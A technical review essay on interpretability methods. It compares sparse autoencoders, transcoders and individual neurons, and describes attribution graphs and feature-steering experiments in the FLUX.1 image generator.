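The SAE scores are poor. A similarity of 0.464 corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees, and the best match among 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score roughly 0.24. Yet the same SAE explained 96.4 percent of the output's variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the output almost perfectly even when its dictionary mostly misses the directions the network uses. This is a reason for caution about SAEs for image generators, which explain much less of the variance.

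The result is surprising because the setting should suit SAEs. They model each vector as a sparse sum of fixed directions. The vectors here have exactly that structure, and the dictionary had room for all the correct directions. The transcoder had a harder task because it never received the output it had to predict, yet its error was about a quarter of the SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can reduce its error with directions that are convenient but not correct, whereas a transcoder must also correctly match inputs to outputs. This explanation fits the role of exceptions in the invented MLP.

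However, the transcoder's success is only relative. A similarity of 0.709 means an angle of about 45 degrees. The transcoder's input directions, which determine the links to earlier features, matched the true ones less well, scoring from 0.42 to 0.59.

The test may also favor transcoders, because the MLP they had to imitate is itself a wide layer with few active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues respond that transcoders still score at least 1.5 times as high as SAEs when their sparsity method differs from the MLP's. The advantage therefore doesn't require an exact match, but every version still used one wide, sparse layer to imitate another. The MLPs in FLUX.1 have no such sparsity built in, so the experiment is good evidence that transcoders outperform SAEs, but much weaker evidence of how well a transcoder would do on an image generator.

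### Whether the neurons are already readable

There may be less need for either method than researchers have assumed. An MLP is itself a sum over neurons, each of which adds its activation times one fixed vector, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_n \sigma\big(w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot h + b_n\big)\, w_n^{\text{out}} + b_2$$

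An MLP layer has the same form as a transcoder and no reconstruction error. If we could say what each of its neurons does, we could read the computation directly.

Researchers turned away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Several 2026 studies argue that the field gave up on neurons too early. Their evidence comes from language models, apart from some work on image classifiers.

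*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can explain a behaviour as sparsely as SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. To see what transcoders add, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) searched 13 public transcoders for "neuron features", whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models, these made up 6 percent of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37 percent for the largest, but they accounted for 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

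A transcoder can predict an MLP's outputs on ordinary text and still respond quite differently from the MLP to small changes in the input, much as a transcoder that had learned $c=a$ would do well until someone removed the car. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the table of slopes from inputs to outputs in a transcoder with the one in the MLP it imitates. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the similarity was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. The test covers only small changes, so it doesn't show how transcoders respond when someone switches a feature off completely.

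Most of the other features also seem somewhat arbitrary. When the team trained a million-feature transcoder twice, from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared both times. That is close to the MLP's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. The team recommends counting this way because the two signs often have different meanings.

Transcoder features captured fine distinctions better than neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, and found a suitable transcoder feature for 76 percent of the phrases but a suitable neuron for almost none. When Gemma had to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings became active, and transcoder features combined two to four neurons into cleaner features for "red". The researchers are not sure how far the model itself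 uses such features. If it does, following a colour through an image generator would require features of this kind.

The broadest claim for neurons came in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, which Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis. It treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90 percent of these sides have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as a single job. The essay also reports that after changes to the architecture of Inception v1, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

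Cammarata now explains the cat-and-car neuron by a V shape common to both, according to a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article in *Media Monitor* (2026). The summary also includes two critics, Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that more than 99.99 percent of what goes on inside the best models is still not understood.

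Shone and Dunlap's companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in an Anthropic research programme, makes the claim more testable by examining what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it adds "John" to the answer in both cases. A neuron with an odd mixture of inputs can thus have a simple effect. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Recalling a fact still usually involves many neurons, though Shone and Dunlap find that most of these represent related concepts.

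The number of neurons may be a bigger obstacle than their meaning. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those MLPs raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9 percent. They also found that most neurons have one dominant function, but accept that some mix several. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit on added loss to 23 language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed at each token fell from 38 percent in the smallest model to 22 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A single behaviour may need far fewer, as the result on verb agreement suggests,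 but a full account of even one token would be very large.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that neurons can mix concepts when a network has too few neurons. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse one with 8,192. A typical neuron in the copy drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, and one combined words for body parts with expressions of time. In contrast, Cammarata reports that smaller image classifiers had neurons for broader concepts, such as all kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. The difference may come from the training, because the copy had to reproduce a fixed set of fine distinctions, whereas a classifier trained from scratch can do its task with coarser ones.

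The available comparison for image generators, by Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues in FLUX.1, favours SAE features over neurons. Neurons might do better in a comparison that separated positive from negative activations and ignored weak ones, as Shabalin and Piotrowski now advise. Results from language models are a good reason to run that comparison, but the outcome could differ in a network that processes image patches and text together.

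## Replacing nonlinear layers with transcoders in FLUX.1

Tracing redness from the word "red" to a patch of a car requires following it through many MLPs. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur and colleagues replace those MLPs in FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders, which use a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. They adapted a procedure that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed for language models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The procedure produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each earlier feature contributed to one later feature on one input.

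### Thirty-two transcoders

Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each text MLP and each image MLP in the first 16 of the 19 double-stream blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, 16 times the length of the vectors it processes. The training vectors came from all four denoising steps of FLUX.1[schnell], run on prompts written by Midjourney users. Training six transcoders takes about ten hours on one H100 GPU, so training all 32 should take two to three days.

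The loss divides the squared error by the variance of the MLP's output and adds a penalty for active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat y\rVert_2^2}{\sum_d \mathrm{Var}(y_d)} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_\rho s_\rho$$

Without the division, the loss would mostly reflect how large an MLP's outputs are. Their typical size differs about 13-fold across blocks, streams and steps, so the plain squared error would differ about 170-fold for equally good approximations.

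The first term is the share of variance that the transcoder misses. By the end of training, it was 4 to 30 percent for image transcoders, which had 82 to 605 active features per token. For text transcoders, it was 0.1 to 1.1 percent, with 23 to 394 active features per token. Mazur and colleagues think the text error is lower because the text MLPs change their vectors less. Padding may also lower it, since most text vectors came from padding positions, which are presumably easier to predict than words.

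The team ran 100,000 prompts and looked for features that were strongly active on some prompts without being extremely rare. Some image features in block 6 (counting from zero) respond to vertical edges or red regions, and some in block 12 respond to hands gripping objects, mirror reflections or the edges of shadows. Text features in block 6 respond to phrases such as "crochet teddy bear", but most of those shown from block 18 respond to the token that ends the prompt. The team suggests that the image tokens already hold most of the prompt's content by then. Because the team searched for clear features, these examples don't show what share of the 49,152 features is interpretable.

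### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Mazur and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs at blocks 6, 12 and 18, in both streams, with three strengths of the sparsity penalty. The SAEs had the same architecture and training, but reconstructed the MLP's output from that same output instead of predicting it from the MLP's input. In all six combinations of block and stream, the transcoders' error was about equal to the SAEs' or modestly lower at the same number of active features.

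A tie is a good result for the transcoder because it has the harder task. But the comparison measures only accuracy, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that an accurate copy can consist mostly of wrong directions. The transcoder's lead was far larger in their language model than in FLUX.1, perhaps because that model's MLPs were sparse by design.

### Why the denoising step matters for text

A transcoder has to work at every denoising step, but the vectors that enter an MLP change from step to step. Mazur and colleagues therefore scaled and shifted the transcoder's input by amounts that depend on the step, as Huang and colleagues had done for SAEs in PixArt-α. To test whether this helps, they retrained the transcoders of blocks 6 and 12 without this adjustment.

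The adjustment made almost no difference in the image stream. At block 12, the error was 28.7 percent of the variance with or without it, and the number of active features per token was 192 with it and 202 without. In the text stream, leaving it out nearly doubled the error at block 6, from 0.9 to 1.7 percent. At block 12, the transcoder reached the same error without it, 0.13 percent, but needed 109 active features instead of 23. Even an error of 1.7 percent is small, so the greater benefit is probably the reduction in active features, since each one may become another node in a graph.

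In principle, a transcoder should not need the denoising step as an input, because the step affects the MLP it approximates only through the MLP's input vector. Providing the step can help only by making a sparse approximation easier, for example by letting the transcoder remove what is typical of that step before it selects features.

Image transcoders may not need this help because noisy image vectors already reveal how noisy they are. Chávez (2026), in *On the Asymptotic Redundancy of Timestep Conditioning in Diffusion Models*, proves a version of this for an older way of mixing pictures with noise. As the number of entries $d$ in the noisy sample $x_t$ grows, its average squared entry approaches

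$$\frac{\lVert x_t\rVert_2^2}{d} \;\to\; 1 + \bar\alpha_t\,(C-1)$$

Here $C$ is the average squared entry of clean pictures, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as noise increases. If $C$ is 0.25, the average squared entry is close to 0.25 for a clean picture and close to 1 for pure noise, so measuring it gives the noise level. The proof requires $C$ to differ from 1 and to be nearly the same for every picture, which may not hold for natural images.

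Chávez's own experiments were inconclusive, but *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025) found that many generative models still work well without the noise level as an input. In FLUX.1, text tokens start every step from the same T5 vectors, which contain no information about the noise. This could explain the difference between the streams, though Mazur and colleagues did not test it. Huang and colleagues' results on image tokens are also consistent with this explanation. When they trained on a random sample of tokens, the adjustment raised the cosine similarity between original and copy only from 0.962 to 0.964 on new data.

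### Making contributions add up

Attention and normalisation are also nonlinear, so replacing the MLPs alone doesn't make the contributions of earlier features add linearly. Mazur and colleagues solve this for one prompt and one denoising step at a time. They run FLUX.1 once, store its intermediate values and build a "local replacement model" from them.

In this model, each attention head keeps the weights $A_{ij}$ from the stored run but still computes its value vectors from whatever reaches it. Each normalisation layer keeps the stored number by which it divides. Each MLP is replaced by its transcoder plus a correction $\varepsilon$, the part of the stored output that the transcoder failed to predict:

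$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat y(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = y_{\text{stored}} - \hat y(x_{\text{stored}})$$

As long as the same features stay active, every operation before the target is now linear, apart from constants. The target is one transcoder feature in one block, at one token. Its total input before the ReLU, $h^*$, is the sum of the contributions $C_u$ of all sources $u$ and a constant $b^*$:

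$$h^* = b^* + \sum_u C_u$$

The sources are the active features of earlier blocks, the corrections, and the text and image vectors that enter the first block. The team explains $h^*$ instead of the feature's activation because, after the ReLU, the value would no longer be a sum of contributions from the sources. Using $h^*$ also lets the team build a graph for an inactive feature, which can show what keeps it off.

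A feature's contribution is its activation $s_u$ times a "virtual weight" $w_u$:

$$C_u = s_u\,w_u, \qquad w_u = (g_u \odot \gamma)\cdot f_u$$

The vector $f_u$ is the direction the feature writes, and $\gamma$ is the gate that scales the block's MLP output. The gradient $g_u$ measures how fast $h^*$ changes as the residual stream changes where $u$ writes to it. A correction contributes in the same way, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $s_u f_u$. The replacement model is linear as long as the set of active features stays the same, so within that limit the gradient is accurate for large changes as well as small ones. The original FLUX.1 may respond differently.

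Dunefsky and colleagues valued transcoders in language models partly because connections through MLPs alone stay the same across inputs. They wanted to know, for instance, whether a later feature that responds to Polish surnames on one input would respond to English surnames on another. FLUX.1 offers less of this benefit because attention lies between its MLPs. The virtual weight includes the attention weights of the stored run, so a graph holds only for its own prompt and step.

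### How text reaches an image feature

Links from text to image need no special rule, because joint attention gives each image patch access to value vectors from both the text and image streams. The gradient passes back from the target patch through the stored attention weights to every text token.

Suppose the target is a redness feature at a patch of the car's bonnet, and an earlier feature with activation 4 is active at the text token "red". One head gives "red" a weight of 0.3 at that patch, and its value and output matrices turn the feature's direction into one that raises the target by 0.5 per unit. A second head gives "red" a weight of 0.2 and lowers the target by 0.5 per unit. With a gate of 1 and no other routes,

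$$C = 4 \times (0.3 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5) = 0.2$$

An averaged attention map would show only the weight of 0.25 on "red". The graph gives the correct sum because it includes each head's output.

A link can also include indirect routes. For example, the feature at "red" may affect the vector at "car" in one block, and that vector may affect the patch in the next. The gradient uses each block's own weights and matrices, unlike the hops of Erel and colleagues. A single link covers only routes that don't pass through another MLP. If a route passes through one, the graph shows one link to a feature of that MLP and another from that feature to the target. Links can also run from image to text.

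The graph shows the total strength of each link but not which heads contributed to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. In the example, the link would have a strength of 0.2, and a researcher would need to investigate further to discover that two heads had made contributions of opposite sign.

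### Expanding, merging and pruning a graph

A single backward pass through the replacement model gives all the links into one feature. Tracing each source feature takes another pass, and the number of passes soon becomes unmanageable, so Mazur and colleagues limit each graph to 1,000, which take about 40 minutes on an H100. After tracing the target, they repeatedly choose the 50 untraced features with the strongest connection to the target through the part of the graph already built. When they reach the limit, they combine the contributions of the remaining features into error terms. Raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 passes doubled the size of the graphs but improved their agreement with ablations only slightly, from a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.69.

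At this stage a feature appears once for every token at which it contributes. Since the usual question is which features took part, the team merges these copies by adding their contributions over positions $p$:

$$\bar C_\rho = \sum_p C_{\rho,p}$$

If a feature contributes 2 at one patch and −2 at another, its merged link is zero. The team stores a map of where each feature was active, but activation has no sign here, so the map doesn't show the cancellation. Merging only after the expansion at least keeps the search from overlooking such a feature.

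Pruning then removes the weaker nodes and links. For each feature, the team takes the absolute values of its incoming links and rescales them to sum to one. With these values in a matrix $N$, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

If one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40 percent of the target's input, that path has a strength of 0.2. The team keeps the features that account for 80 percent of the influence in each stream, then the links that account for 98 percent of what remains. Separate thresholds for text and image prevent one stream from crowding out the other. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that raises the target along one path and lowers it equally along another counts as influential even though its net effect is zero.

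The table gives median sizes for 51 graphs with image targets and 35 with text targets.

| Stage | Nodes, image | Links, image | Nodes, text | Links, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After expansion | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

Because 16,000 links are too many to read one by one, the team usually inspected 50 to 100 nodes of a graph and grouped features that were active on the same tokens. Any short account of such a graph, for example that redness reached the car from the word "red", therefore also depends on which nodes the team chose.

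### How closely the replacement matches FLUX.1

Mazur and colleagues report a cosine similarity close to 1, another of 0.78 and a rank correlation of about 0.7, each of which measures something different.

The similarity close to 1 was measured on the local replacement model, which includes corrections for the transcoders' errors. The team used this model for one denoising step at a time, ran the other steps normally and compared the final latents with those of FLUX.1 on 512 prompts. The mean similarity was 0.985 with the replacement at the first step and rose to 1.000 at the last. The small gap comes from rounding errors, which later steps amplify. This comparison is a useful check on the code, but it doesn't test the transcoders. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would pass, because the correction would then contain the MLP's entire output. Ameisen and colleagues likewise caution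 that an exact match on one prompt doesn't guarantee that the replacement and the original use the same mechanisms.

The figure of 0.78 measures how well the transcoders work without the corrections. The team replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders at every step and let attention and normalisation run normally. The final latents had a mean cosine similarity of 0.784 to the originals. In the examples shown, the composition, object placement and style survived, while textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. This is a demanding test because errors can accumulate over 16 blocks and four steps, but the number is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the similarity between pictures made from the same noise with different prompts.

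The team repeated this test on two other models and found a mean similarity of 0.838 for FLUX.1[dev], which uses 50 steps, and 0.922 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The greater accuracy for Stable Diffusion came with much less sparsity, since its image transcoders had 867 to 2,986 active features per token.

Neither test shows whether the links in a graph are right. To check the links, the team ablated features in the original FLUX.1, where attention can change. From each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They removed one feature at a time, at a single token, by subtracting $s_u f_u$ from the MLP's output, and recorded how much the total input of each of the other 29 changed. They then compared these changes with the influence $B$ that the graph predicted.

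The rank correlation averaged 0.68 for graphs with image targets and 0.55 for those with text targets. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Ameisen and colleagues obtained 0.72 in a similar test on a language model. For the other two image generators, the median correlation was 0.64 in FLUX.1[dev] and 0.57 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 0.69 for image targets in FLUX.1[schnell].

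This is the best evidence that the graphs describe FLUX.1 itself, since a graph built from arbitrary features would be unlikely to predict the effects of ablations. The influence $B$ has neither a sign nor a unit, so the test checks only the relative size of effects, not whether one feature raises or lowers another. Features with similar predicted influence can differ tenfold or more in their actual effect. The 86 targets also come from the team's case studies and are not a random sample.

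Long chains of links are probably less reliable than short ones. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in a language model and its local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

### How much of a feature the graph explains

The contributions add up to $h^* - b^*$, the target's input minus the constant, so one can calculate each kind of source's share. The table gives the average shares in the pruned graphs.

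| Source | Text targets | Image targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Error terms | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Vectors entering the first block | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Contributions below the thresholds | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Removed by pruning | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The graph traces most of a text feature's input to other features, but less than half of an image feature's. Mazur and colleagues say that a graph for an image feature should count as explaining roughly half of the target's input. The error terms combine what the transcoders failed to predict with the features that the search had no budget to trace. Better transcoders would reduce the prediction errors, and a larger budget would leave fewer features untraced. The shares are signed, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the unexplained influences may be larger than the 30 percent figure suggests.

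These figures cover only the last link before the target. If features supply 46 percent of an image target's input, and earlier features supply 46 percent of the input to each of those, only about 21 percent of the signal passes through features at both stages. Real graphs won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples shows the same pattern. A language-model graph built, like those for FLUX.1, from a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 on a measure that gives credit for partly explained nodes, but only 0.37 on one that favors complete explanations.

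### What stays outside the graph

The graph uses the stored attention weights but doesn't explain them. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this made their graphs essentially useless. In one example, a language model reads about "Aunt Sally" and must predict the word after a later "Aunt". The graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, if an image generator given "a black car and a white clock" produces a white car, a graph could show that information from "white" reached the car's patches, but not why those patches attended to "white".

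Kamath and colleagues developed a remedy for language models. An attention score is a product of two vectors, so if SAEs split both into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$q_i\cdot k_j \;\approx\; \sum_{a,b} s_a\,s_b\; f_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K f_b$$

Here $a$ runs over the features at the attending token and $b$ over those at the token it attends to. The approximation leaves out offsets and reconstruction errors. In the example, heads on the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally" partly because a feature for names of aunts and uncles is active there. When the team suppressed this feature's effect on the attention scores, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. The method explains each score separately, so it doesn't automatically show why one token received more attention than the others after the softmax. It also uses SAEs in place of transcoders, which makes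 the links through MLPs nonlinear again.

Some of the prompt's influence does not appear as a source in the graphs for FLUX.1. T5 has already mixed information between the words before the first block, and the graph starts from T5's output. The pooled CLIP vector acts through scales, shifts and gates, which are constants in the replacement model, so any redness it added would be included in $b^*$ and the virtual weights. From the second step onwards, the image input also contains the results of earlier steps, so a graph for the last step may trace redness back only as far as a half-finished car in that input.

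The graphs end before the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks, leaving out 41 of the model's 57 blocks. The single-stream blocks would need 38 more transcoders, which exceeded the team's computing budget. Their MLPs also process both text and image tokens, so they don't belong to either stream.

Most importantly, each graph explains only one feature, in one block, at one token and one denoising step. The sparsest image transcoder has an average of 82 active features per token, so there are about 84,000 possible targets in that block at a single step. Tracing them all at 40 minutes each would take one H100 more than six years.

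## Tests of the traced circuits by intervention

Researchers can test an attribution graph by changing a feature and checking the finished picture. If the graph lists a feature as a major source of redness, changing that feature should change how red the picture is. Mazur and colleagues ran ten experiments of this kind on FLUX.1[schnell]. The most informative experiments change features that researchers would not have singled out from an attention map or a list of active features, because these experiments can show what the graph adds.

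### How the team chose its cases and judged the pictures

The team chose its cases by inspecting roughly 2,000 features and picking interesting ones. The results therefore show what graphs can do in favourable cases, but give little evidence of how often the graph of a randomly chosen feature would lead to a successful edit.

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, rested mostly on a few pictures per case. For the October version, the team ran each case on 8 to 17 prompts with 3 to 30 random seeds, and people labelled the results without knowing which intervention had produced each picture. For each of 4,099 items, an annotator saw the prompt and the picture with and without the intervention, then answered one fixed question by choosing from a set list of answers. Five of the experiments had three annotators, whose agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and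 1 is perfect. The other five, including the important one on colour, had a single annotator. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then answered the same questions. With its labels, all the comparisons kept the same direction, but some effects became much smaller.

Blind labelling prevents graders' hopes from biasing the labels, but it can't correct for the choice of cases. Tests on larger grids weakened some early claims. In the first version, one intervention turned a dog into a cat on every seed the team tried, but on the larger grid it worked in about a third of the pictures.

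To "suppress" a feature, the team multiplies its activation by a chosen negative strength, so at −30 an activation of 2 becomes −60 rather than 0. As with Cywiński and Deja's negative multipliers, success shows that the feature's direction can control the picture, but not that the picture normally depends on it.

### When text features lose their influence

To find out when the prompt matters, Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps and compared the absolute contributions of text and image tokens. They repeated this on FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at matching noise levels. The table gives the text tokens' share in percent.

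| Noise level | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 89.9 | 77.9 | 91.5 |
| about 0.75 | 28.6 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| about 0.5 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 56.2 |
| about 0.25 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 36.1 |

In FLUX.1[schnell], the share of links between text and image also fell, from 14.9 to 2.0 percent. Part of this shift follows from how diffusion works. From the second step on, the image already carries information that earlier steps took from the prompt, and the graph attributes this information to the image. The final 5.4 percent therefore measures only what text adds directly at that step, and the prompt's share in the finished picture must be far larger.

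The team confirmed the timing by suppressing text features for "cat" during either the first two or the last two steps, on 12 prompts with three seeds each. The early intervention removed the cat from 72.2 percent of the pictures, and the late one removed it from none. This agrees with the pruning experiment on Qwen-Image, where removing the heads that attend most to the prompt had little effect in later steps. In a separate example, suppressing watercolour features removed the style when done early and changed nothing visible when done late. Tinaz and colleagues found that style edits worked best in the middle of a 50-step run. The two results need not conflict, because the first two of four steps cover half of the path from noise to picture.

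The cat test is good evidence that the graphs get the timing right, but weak evidence that they are better than attention maps. The team describes the shift from prompt to image as already known, and researchers might well have inferred it from how much image tokens attend to text at each step.

The two FLUX models agree closely from the second noise level on. FLUX.1[dev] starts lower mainly because six of its 20 target features were barely active in pure noise. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the shift goes only about halfway, and much of the remaining text influence comes directly from the encoded prompt rather than through text features. This direct path still supplied 17.2 percent of the contributions at the last noise level, compared with 1.0 percent in FLUX.1[schnell]. The team repeated only the graphs on the other models, not the cat test.

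### Features outside the concept's own words

For "a baseball bat on a table", an obvious feature to steer is the one active on the words "baseball bat". The graph also lists text features that respond in other prompts to words such as "batter", "glove" and "hand". The team kept the influential ones that were not active on the concept's own words and called them context features. Steering multiplies a feature's activation, so it can't change a feature whose activation is zero everywhere. The context features must therefore have been active elsewhere in the prompt, perhaps on other words or on padding, where an attention map for "bat" would miss them.

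Across 16 prompts with three seeds each, suppressing the concept features replaced or removed the object in 45.8 percent of the pictures, while suppressing the context features did so in 6.3 percent. Suppressing the context features mostly left a bat-shaped object that no longer looked like baseball equipment, such as a plain wooden stick. Annotators reported this outcome in 87.5 percent of the pictures, compared with 27.1 percent for the concept features. With both sets suppressed, a recognisable bat remained in only 2.1 percent.

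The vision-language model's labels gave a rate of only 37.5 percent, instead of 87.5 percent. Of 114 stick-like objects that the annotators no longer recognised as baseball bats, the model labelled 53 as clear bats. The three annotators agreed with one another in 79 percent of judgements, but with the model in only 49 percent. The distinction between a bat and a stick is partly subjective, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The model's labels also showed that context features produced this outcome more often than concept features.

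The context features can also change which meaning of a word appears. Given only "a bat", FLUX.1[schnell] drew the animal on all five seeds in an early test, but the graph also contained baseball features with positive contributions. Multiplying such features by 30 produced the baseball meaning in 33 percent of pictures on the later grid, and multiplying them by 100 produced it in 70 percent. A list of all active features would also have included the baseball features, but it would not have shown that they contributed to the representation of the bat.

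### Turning a dog into a cat

Links in a graph can be negative, which attention weights can't be. In the graph of an image feature for cats, the team found a text feature that is most active on the word "dog" and has many negative links. The team hypothesized that this "suppressor" keeps cats out of pictures of dogs.

The test used 12 prompts with three seeds each, giving 36 pictures per condition. Suppressing only the dog features produced a cat in one picture (2.8 percent), and suppressing only the suppressor produced none. Suppressing both produced a cat in 13 pictures (36.1 percent). On prompts that asked for a cat, suppressing the cat features removed it in 88.9 percent of cases, so these features clearly affect whether a cat appears.

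The results are harder to compare because the strengths differed. The team used −60 when it changed one set of features, but −20 for the dog features and −30 for the suppressor when it changed both. Greater strength therefore can't explain why the combination worked better. But −60 may have been too strong, damaging the picture so badly that no animal could replace the dog. Suppressing the dog features alone at −20 would have been the natural control.

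The negative multiplier also makes it hard to conclude that the feature normally suppresses cats. Suppose the feature lowers the input of a cat feature by 2. Setting it to zero would raise that input by 2, but multiplying it by −30 turns the contribution of −2 into +60. The intervention then actively pushes towards a cat as well as removing the suppression. The result supports the sign of the links in the graph, which the ablation tests of these graphs didn't check. It doesn't show whether a dog prompt would begin to produce cats if the suppressor were merely absent.

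### Finding the right place to intervene

A graph can help researchers choose between features that look equally suitable. In block 12, the team found an image feature that is active on reflections in water and mirrors. Its graph repeatedly contained a similar feature from block 11, which contributed about ten times as much as any other. The team guessed that the earlier feature was closer to the origin of the concept and would be easier to change without side effects.

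Suppressing the earlier feature removed the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures and left the reflecting surface intact in 86.4 percent of those. Suppressing the later feature left the surface intact in only 37.5 percent of the pictures that lost their reflection. Suppressing unrelated control features changed nothing. The vision-language model classified the reflection as removed in only 16 pictures instead of 44, but its classifications also showed that suppressing the earlier feature left the surface intact more often.

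A test of position examines the exchange between text and image more directly. For "a red house on the left, a blue car on the right", the graph of a redness feature contains text features for "left". When the two objects are swapped in the prompt, the graph contains features for "right" instead. These location features are active on the whole phrase that describes the red object, so the graph shows which position goes with which colour. The team found no clearly interpretable features for position among the image tokens.

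The team then multiplied the features for "right" by 10 and those for "left" by −10. The red object moved to the right half in 85 percent of pictures, compared with 39 percent when only the "left" features were changed at the same strength. The opposite intervention did not change the layout in 97.5 percent of cases, as expected, since the object was already on the left. The usable range of strengths was narrow. At a strength of 3 almost nothing changed, and at 30 the annotators judged 59 of 80 pictures degraded beyond recognition.

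### A white stop sign

FLUX.1[schnell] tends to draw a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one. The graph of a redness feature in block 10 suggests why. Text features that associate stop signs with red contribute positively, and features that respond to "white" contribute negatively. To illustrate with invented numbers, if "stop sign" contributes 12 and "white" contributes −5, the total is 7 and the redness feature stays active.

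If this account is right, suppressing the redness feature alone will often fail, because the associations with "stop sign" can reintroduce redness elsewhere. Suppressing the text sources too should work better. It did in the first version of the paper, but that intervention also changed more features, and changing almost any additional features might have helped.

The October version therefore compares sets of equal size. In each of four conditions, the team suppressed the target feature together with three text features as companions, multiplying every one by −80 at every step. The conditions differed only in how the team selected the companions:

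- by how active they were on the words of the prompt;
- by how much their activation differed from that on a neutral prompt;
- by how often they were active together with the target across 48 prompts (co-activation);
- from the target's attribution graph.

The test used eight prompts that specify an unusual colour, with 30 seeds each. It also included pictures made with no intervention and pictures made with only the target suppressed.

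The annotator found the requested colour in 36.2 percent of the pictures without any intervention, 82.1 percent with companions from the graph, and 76.7 percent with companions from co-activation. The difference between the two methods, 13 pictures in 240, is not statistically significant. The graph's companions destroyed the object in 13.8 percent of the pictures, and those from co-activation did so in 21.7 percent. The team counts this gap as an advantage of the graph, but under the vision-language model's labels it shrinks from 7.9 to 2.5 points and is no longer significant. All the pictures also come from eight prompts, so they provide weaker evidence than 240 independent pictures would.

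The next table gives the model's labels for all three generators. It includes only pictures that were red without the intervention, which leaves 111, 83 and 99 per condition. Each cell gives the percentage with the requested colour, followed by the percentage in which the object was destroyed.

| Companions | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, target only | 21.6 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 2.4 | 22.2 / 0.0 |
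| Activation on the prompt | 52.3 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 42.2 | 36.4 / 1.0 |
| Contrast with neutral prompt | 17.1 / 82.0 | 22.9 / 77.1 | 24.2 / 63.6 |
| Co-activation | 72.1 / 18.0 | 62.7 / 31.3 | 41.4 / 57.6 |
| Attribution graph | 79.3 / 13.5 | 81.9 / 7.2 | 65.7 / 33.3 |

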